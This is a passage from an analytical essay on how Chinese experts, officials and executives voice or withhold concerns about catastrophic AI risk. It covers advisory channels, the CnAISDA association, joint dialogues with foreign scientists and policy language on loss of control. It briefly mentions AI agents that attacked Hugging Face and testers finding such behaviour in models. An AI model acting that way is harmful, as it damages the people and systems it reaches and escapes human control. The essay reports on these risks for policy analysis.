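| Trust in the state | Calm about Chinese AI | Calm about Chinese AI | Calm | Less calm |
| Culture | Calm | Calm | Calm | Calmer than their US colleagues |
| Observed so far | Mostly silent; a few dismiss the warnings | Several warn of extinction or loss of control | Mostly calm or busy catching up | Too few cases to judge |

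The professors' warnings are strong evidence against culture as a general explanation. Like the executives, the professors know that Chinese models lag, and some of them distrust Washington, yet they still warn about the risks, often to Chinese audiences. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the experts behind China's new AI safety association appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. The executives' silence is therefore probably related to running a company, which brings investors, customers, a need for chips and more that the state could take away. Comparing executives with professors can't show which of these matters most.

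Private conversations are more revealing, because executives who are afraid to discuss extinction publicly should sound more alarmed in private. Public and private comments about chips do differ this way. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese officials insist in public that the country has no interest in importing American chips, while analysts admit in private that its AI companies will suffer badly without them.

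There is much less sign of a gap between private and public views on AI risk than on chips. Interconnected (2026), a technology newsletter, describes a visit to Chinese laboratories that spring. Researchers from several of them defined AGI as the moment when "the AI can replace me", and sounded more fascinated than worried. Lambert met with confusion rather than private fears, and the engineers who spoke to Lin in September were mainly interested in catching up. If people will contradict the official line on chips in private, some of them could also have admitted that they feared AI.

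This is the best evidence that many people in the industry are sincerely unalarmed, but it has gaps. The visitors describe researchers more than founders, and a researcher whose colleagues are listening may not say everything. The accounts by Lambert and Interconnected date from about the same time and may describe some of the same meetings, which took place before the attack on Hugging Face. The people who admitted the problem with chips were analysts, who may be more used to speaking frankly to foreigners.

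If founders think roughly as their researchers do, free speech would probably not immediately produce an American-style debate about extinction. A few people at the AGI laboratories would join in, as DeepSeek's staff have nearly done already. Executives might use their freedom more to criticise Beijing's policies on chips or the rapid adoption of AI.

Chinese researchers at American companies could help separate the effects of culture from those of circumstances, because they see the same models as their colleagues and do not depend on Beijing for their jobs. Meta's Shengjia Zhao, who studied at Tsinghua, signed the employees' letter in July. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now works for Tencent, has talked publicly about China's lag. Two examples prove little, and a better test would compare how often Chinese and other employees with similar jobs signed the letter, though some Chinese signatories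 may have withheld their names to protect relatives at home.

Xu's claim that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks can be tested further once Chinese models reach the level of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. At the average lag of seven months, that should happen in early 2027, or somewhat later if the chip controls widen the gap. If Xu is right, some developers should then begin to describe such behaviour in their own models. If foreign testers keep finding it and Chinese executives still say nothing, the lag will no longer be a good explanation for their silence.

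## Where are concerns about catastrophic AI risk voiced instead?

Chinese experts and companies can raise concerns about catastrophic AI risk outside public debate, through channels ranging from formal advice to the state to private chat groups. A company that found it was losing control of its own model, for example, could tell officials without telling the public. Scientists and policy scholars do most of the talking in the official channels. Executives appear less often, although the head of one leading developer has signed an international statement on limits that frontier AI should not cross.

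### Advice to the state

American technology executives often dominate their country's debates on AI policy. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, according to Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies instead, and officials consult them when developing policy. Their universities are generally led by Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

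*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes the path from idea to rule as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events create a need for policy, and officials interpret them in light of Xi's views and Party ideology. Academics, journalists and company researchers propose policies and debate them. Ministries and Party bodies, above all the CAC, then write the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction but does not seem to write specific AI rules himself.

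Delivery riders benefited from this process. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article, drawing on research by labour sociologists, described how riders were exploited and endangered by the algorithms that set their routes and delivery times. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC had added the issue to its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to schedule workers have had to protect fair pay and adequate rest for them.

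Companies used the same process more quietly. While the CAC was preparing rules on AI-generated media, technology companies persuaded it to replace the word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". Chinese companies can therefore influence regulation without their chief executives speaking publicly, though in this case they wanted the technology to sound less dangerous.

The riders' case is a partial exception to Yaqiu Wang's claim that people in China can't turn complaints into pressure on companies. It is less encouraging for people worried about extinction, because the riders were already getting hurt and readers could picture the problem. The CAC also had its own reason to regulate these algorithms, since the news app Toutiao had weakened the Party's control over which stories people saw. The riders' supporters added a provision to rules that were already being prepared.

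State media and research institutes also write internal reports for officials, known as *neican* (内参), which the public does not see. An expert could be blunter about AI in these reports than in a newspaper. But outsiders can't tell how many of them deal with catastrophic risk or whether any leader has acted on one. Sheehan's method doesn't help, because he works backwards from finished rules to their origins and so would miss advice that leaders read and ignored.

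### How loss of control reached the official texts

One concern can be traced from experts to the leadership. In 2021 Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum five years later that "development is paramount", co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. It is probably the same paper that Huang Tiejun wrote with six colleagues that year. The paper describes a system that improves itself recursively until an "intelligence explosion" leaves human abilities far behind. It argues that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

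Sheehan notes that researchers elsewhere had already made this argument. The paper mattered because of Gao's position. He served on several high-level advisory bodies, and as of 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. He had access to China's leaders, though this doesn't show that he used it to warn them.

In September of the same year, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, issued six ethical norms for AI. One called on developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Senior leaders had talked for years about "controllable" AI, but Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's own control of the technology. The norms were not binding and came from a single ministry.

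The idea quickly gained prominence after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. That October Xi introduced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the committee's call almost word for word.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for the following years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so Sheehan looked at the surrounding text to interpret the phrase. It came after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, in a passage that also covered disaster relief. AI-generated content came up in a separate section. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale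 threats to the public in mind, though not necessarily runaway AI. An official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A provincial official writing in the People's Daily came closer to the experts' concern and asked for research on "frontier safety technology".

Two months later, the first AI Safety Governance Framework described a future AI that competes with people for control. In April 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That September, the second Framework made preventing loss of control a principle. Xi still used nearly the same words as Xue's committee when he spoke in Shanghai in July 2026.

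The wording is good evidence that the leadership adopted language from an expert committee. It is weaker evidence that the experts convinced anyone to share their fears, because Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to use such language. Chinese officials worried about being left out of international rule-making, and in November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks in Britain, which placed no new duties on its signatories.

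Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Americans had to push hard to get AI safety onto the two leaders' agenda. He says Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder", then realised that discussing the subject had little downside. He does not claim to know whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over".

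The warning also became somewhat weaker. Gao and his co-authors treated catastrophe as the expected result of doing too little. The Framework lists it as one item among many and calls development the first priority. Gao's own tone had changed too, and by July 2024 he was describing artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. The concern took about three years to get from his paper into the Framework. Two years after that, officials were still drafting the first mandatory standard for AI agents.

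### The experts' own association

The same group of experts has also built an organisation. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris, and its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. (MIRI dates it to June 2025, but Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was already writing about its launch in February.)

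Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to the founding of the British and American institutes in late 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject. Rumours followed, and several groups seemed to be competing to become the institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The eventual solution was a network of existing bodies, which spared the government from choosing one group over the others.

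The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. The best-known scientists and scholars involved are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Singer and colleagues describe the members as universities, state-backed research centres and ministry institutes, so the companies that build most of China's leading models are missing.

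These experts can use words that Chinese executives avoid. In a document from the launch, the association asks scientists and governments to prepare for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version contains the same phrase, so it is not just for foreign readers. The two versions differ slightly. In English the association asks for "early warning thresholds", which suggests a defined level of danger, while in Chinese it asks only for early warning. The association's name also puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese.

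CnAISDA's main audience is abroad. In mid-2025 its website was only in English, and it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though several of its members did. Fu said the association had government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they could not determine which part of the government had given it.

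They suspect the government backed the association mainly to get a seat in international talks. They also suggest the association may have influenced the April 2025 Politburo session. That is possible, but the session came only two months after the launch, and the Third Plenum had already called for AI safety oversight. If the association's experts did sway the leadership, they probably did so more through their earlier advisory work than through the new association.

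Fu, CnAISDA's most prominent supporter, also defends the Chinese companies' practice of releasing models openly. In her article on the launch, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She acknowledged that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. She is therefore not an obvious ally for someone who wants to tell Alibaba or DeepSeek to keep a dangerous model closed.

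### Meetings with foreign experts

Chinese scientists have signed some of their starkest warnings jointly with foreign colleagues. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated action to keep uncontrolled frontier AI from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". In an early version of their Science article that month, Yao and Xue also joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in asking major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

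The second dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024 and produced a joint statement on red lines that AI developers should not cross. Sheehan reports that Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed it alongside respected scientists. This seems to be the closest any head of a leading Chinese developer has come to doing what Altman and Amodei did in 2023, when they signed the statement on extinction. Zhipu also signed the Seoul safety commitments two months after the dialogue, and it later listed its shares and kept releasing models.

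Other companies could have followed Zhang without much obvious danger, and a few took the smaller step of signing a collective statement. MiniMax and the start-up 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Signing a collective statement is safer than writing a personal essay because signatories don't have to explain how the warning applies to their own companies, but it is also weaker evidence of what they think. Zhang may have signed because he feared catastrophe, because he respected Yao, or because it helped his company's reputation abroad.

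Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from two countries meet without formally representing their governments, are more discreet. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads, have held one on AI and national security since 2019. These meetings helped prepare the way for official talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). This shows that unofficial meetings can lead to official ones. But the Geneva talks concentrated on military uses of AI, so they do not show that fear of extinction reached either government this way.

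The official talks then stopped for two years, while the unofficial ones went on. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, discussed the unofficial talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The shared concerns it covers are AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Experts from rival countries may find these easier to discuss than extinction, since both governments already worry about them. But in April 2025 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argued for rebuilding trust with the US to "address the existential risks of AI".

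Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that even if neither side trusts the other, participants in such meetings can at least learn whether the other side understands a risk. An official may claim to take a danger very seriously, but in a long technical conversation it often becomes obvious whether anyone has worked on it. He would also share some testing methods, which is delicate because a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that a country would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

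Sheehan would end the talks if Beijing used them only to bargain for looser chip controls. Some in China are also suspicious of the talks' purpose. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a China Daily essay republished by the Tsinghua centre, Dong (2025) asks why warnings of human extinction have not produced more cooperation. Dong attributes this to competition among countries and companies to define the risk. In Dong's view, when Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, they make their own technology giants seem both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong still wants solid research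 and practical safeguards. With this argument, a Chinese expert can take part in the discussion of extinction while treating the American version of it as a bid for influence.

Chinese experts have also spoken directly to American politicians, as Xue and Zeng did on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026. Readers in China could learn of the panel from a commentary, which Duff found concentrated on Sanders. An American senator is probably a safer subject for an editor there than a Chinese professor's alarm. Sanders is one member of a divided Congress, and neither government is known to have changed a policy because of the panel.

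### Concordia AI as a go-between

Many of these conversations need an intermediary who knows both sides, and Concordia AI, Brian Tse's consultancy, specialises in that role. It organises discussions on AI safety in China, interviews Chinese scientists and publishes an annual report on safety work in the country. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led.

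Scientists can speak frankly in its interviews. In one from March 2024, Zeng said that a superintelligence might "see humans as humans see ants". The annual reports count what Chinese researchers publish, which is a good way to answer influential voices abroad who claimed that China did not care about AI risk. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, a podcast with Tse and Ng, takes those claims as its starting point.

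Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. It also sees regulators' concerns shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do. But the growth in papers is only indirect evidence about companies. When Sheehan looked at this research in 2024, much of it came from university groups, and the leading Chinese AI companies published relatively little, unlike American ones. Concordia also found that half of the ten leading developers reported no safety results, which suggests that the companies are still well behind the academics.

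Foreigners rely heavily on Concordia to explain Chinese attitudes. CNA, The New York Times and the reporter Liza Lin all quoted its staff on the subject in 2026. Its staff know the field well and seem willing to say unwelcome things, but they need good relations with Chinese institutions to do their work, and foreign reporters who call the same few people will hear similar answers. It is much harder to find out how much Chinese officials or executives listen to Concordia.

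### WeChat accounts and Zhihu threads

Engineers and enthusiasts can follow the American debate on specialist WeChat accounts and Zhihu. Writers there discuss extinction freely but are careful about the Party. Duff thinks they may significantly influence policymakers and important employees of AI companies. He bases this partly on Sheehan's account of regulation, in which Chinese academics and journalists pick up foreign ideas and officials later use them. For example, people in China were studying New York City's transparency requirements while the country was preparing its early algorithm rules. The mechanism is plausible, but Duff does not identify an official or executive who changed their mind after reading one of the articles.

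He also concludes that Chinese developers are unlikely to build advanced AI without having heard of loss of control. But Nathan Lambert met with confusion when he asked researchers at Chinese laboratories about long-term risk, which suggests that this awareness is shallow in places. Both observations could be accurate, because an engineer may have read a summary of "AI 2027" without understanding how it relates to his work.

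Duff suggests that Chinese participants in Track 2 meetings who follow technology will probably know the basic American scenarios already, so the experts could spend less time explaining them and more on what to do.

### Chat groups and closed doors

Outsiders know least about private conversations, where executives might admit to fears that they keep from the public.

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* gives a rare first-hand account of several WeChat groups where leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors talk. The policy blogger who wrote it belongs to these groups. When Amodei wrote about DeepSeek and chip controls, many members thought he was not entirely wrong, but they found his article small-minded and thought it left out inconvenient facts. One engineer complained that Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg were all calling for restrictions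 on Chinese AI.

This is consistent with people in the industry speaking fairly freely among themselves, since conceding a point to Amodei is not the official line. But the members were discussing competition, and the account doesn't show whether they ever talk about extinction. The blogger also chose which remarks to pass on. A WeChat group is only partly private, because Tencent runs the service under Chinese law and any member can take a screenshot.

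Conferences also have closed sessions. Sheehan mentions closed-door discussions on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, but he describes them together with the public talks, so readers cannot tell what people said only in private. The public talks were quite frank. Yao, a famous scientist, told the audience that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated". His talk suggests that professors, at least, can raise the subject in public.

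Researchers who interview people privately usually publish their conclusions but not the conversations. Singer and colleagues judged that the people behind CnAISDA were sincere, but their interviews concerned policy experts more than company founders. In a wider assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang describe the reaction in Chinese technology and policy circles as scepticism rather than outright rejection, and consider it similar to the reaction in the US. The official hostility to Amodei's plan therefore seems a poor guide to what people in the industry think.

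Surveys have not shown how the staff and founders of Chinese AI companies view catastrophic risk. The one that Corvino and Li (2024) described in *Survey* covered students at two elite universities, 80 percent of whom expected AI to do more good than harm.

The evidence of what people in China's AI industry say privately consists of a few bloggers' and visitors' impressions, some anonymous quotations and one leaked meeting with investors. None of it includes a named Chinese chief executive saying that AI might kill everyone. Such conversations may still have happened, since executives rarely let foreign researchers listen to their private talks with officials or with each other.

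### What the American debate adds

Chinese channels have some advantages. Experts from companies, universities and the government write technical standards together, and the state can make companies follow them, while most promises American executives exchange are voluntary. An engineer who gets a reliable off switch required in a mandatory standard may therefore do more for safety than a chief executive who writes a long essay. Sheehan thinks China's system of registration, testing and standards has worked without dramatically slowing innovation, and that Americans could learn from parts of it.

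However, experts on frontier risk have influence only if officials want to listen, and Lee points out that the security and industrial agencies have far more authority than these experts do. If those agencies reject a proposal, its supporters have few ways to appeal to the public.

Public argument also puts pressure on companies that confidential advice cannot. OpenAI could hardly ignore Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. If Moonshot made the same promise in a confidential filing to the CAC, DeepSeek would not have to match it, journalists could not ask whether Moonshot had kept it, and Moonshot's engineers could not quote it to their managers. The CAC could enforce the promise, but only if it cared about it as much as about forbidden content.

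American executives also use private channels, as the leaked bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress showed. But they leave a long public record too, which critics such as Zvi examine line by line. Zhang Peng's signature on the Beijing red lines is one of the few comparable records for a Chinese chief executive, and anyone could use it to ask whether Z.ai's models have stayed within those lines.
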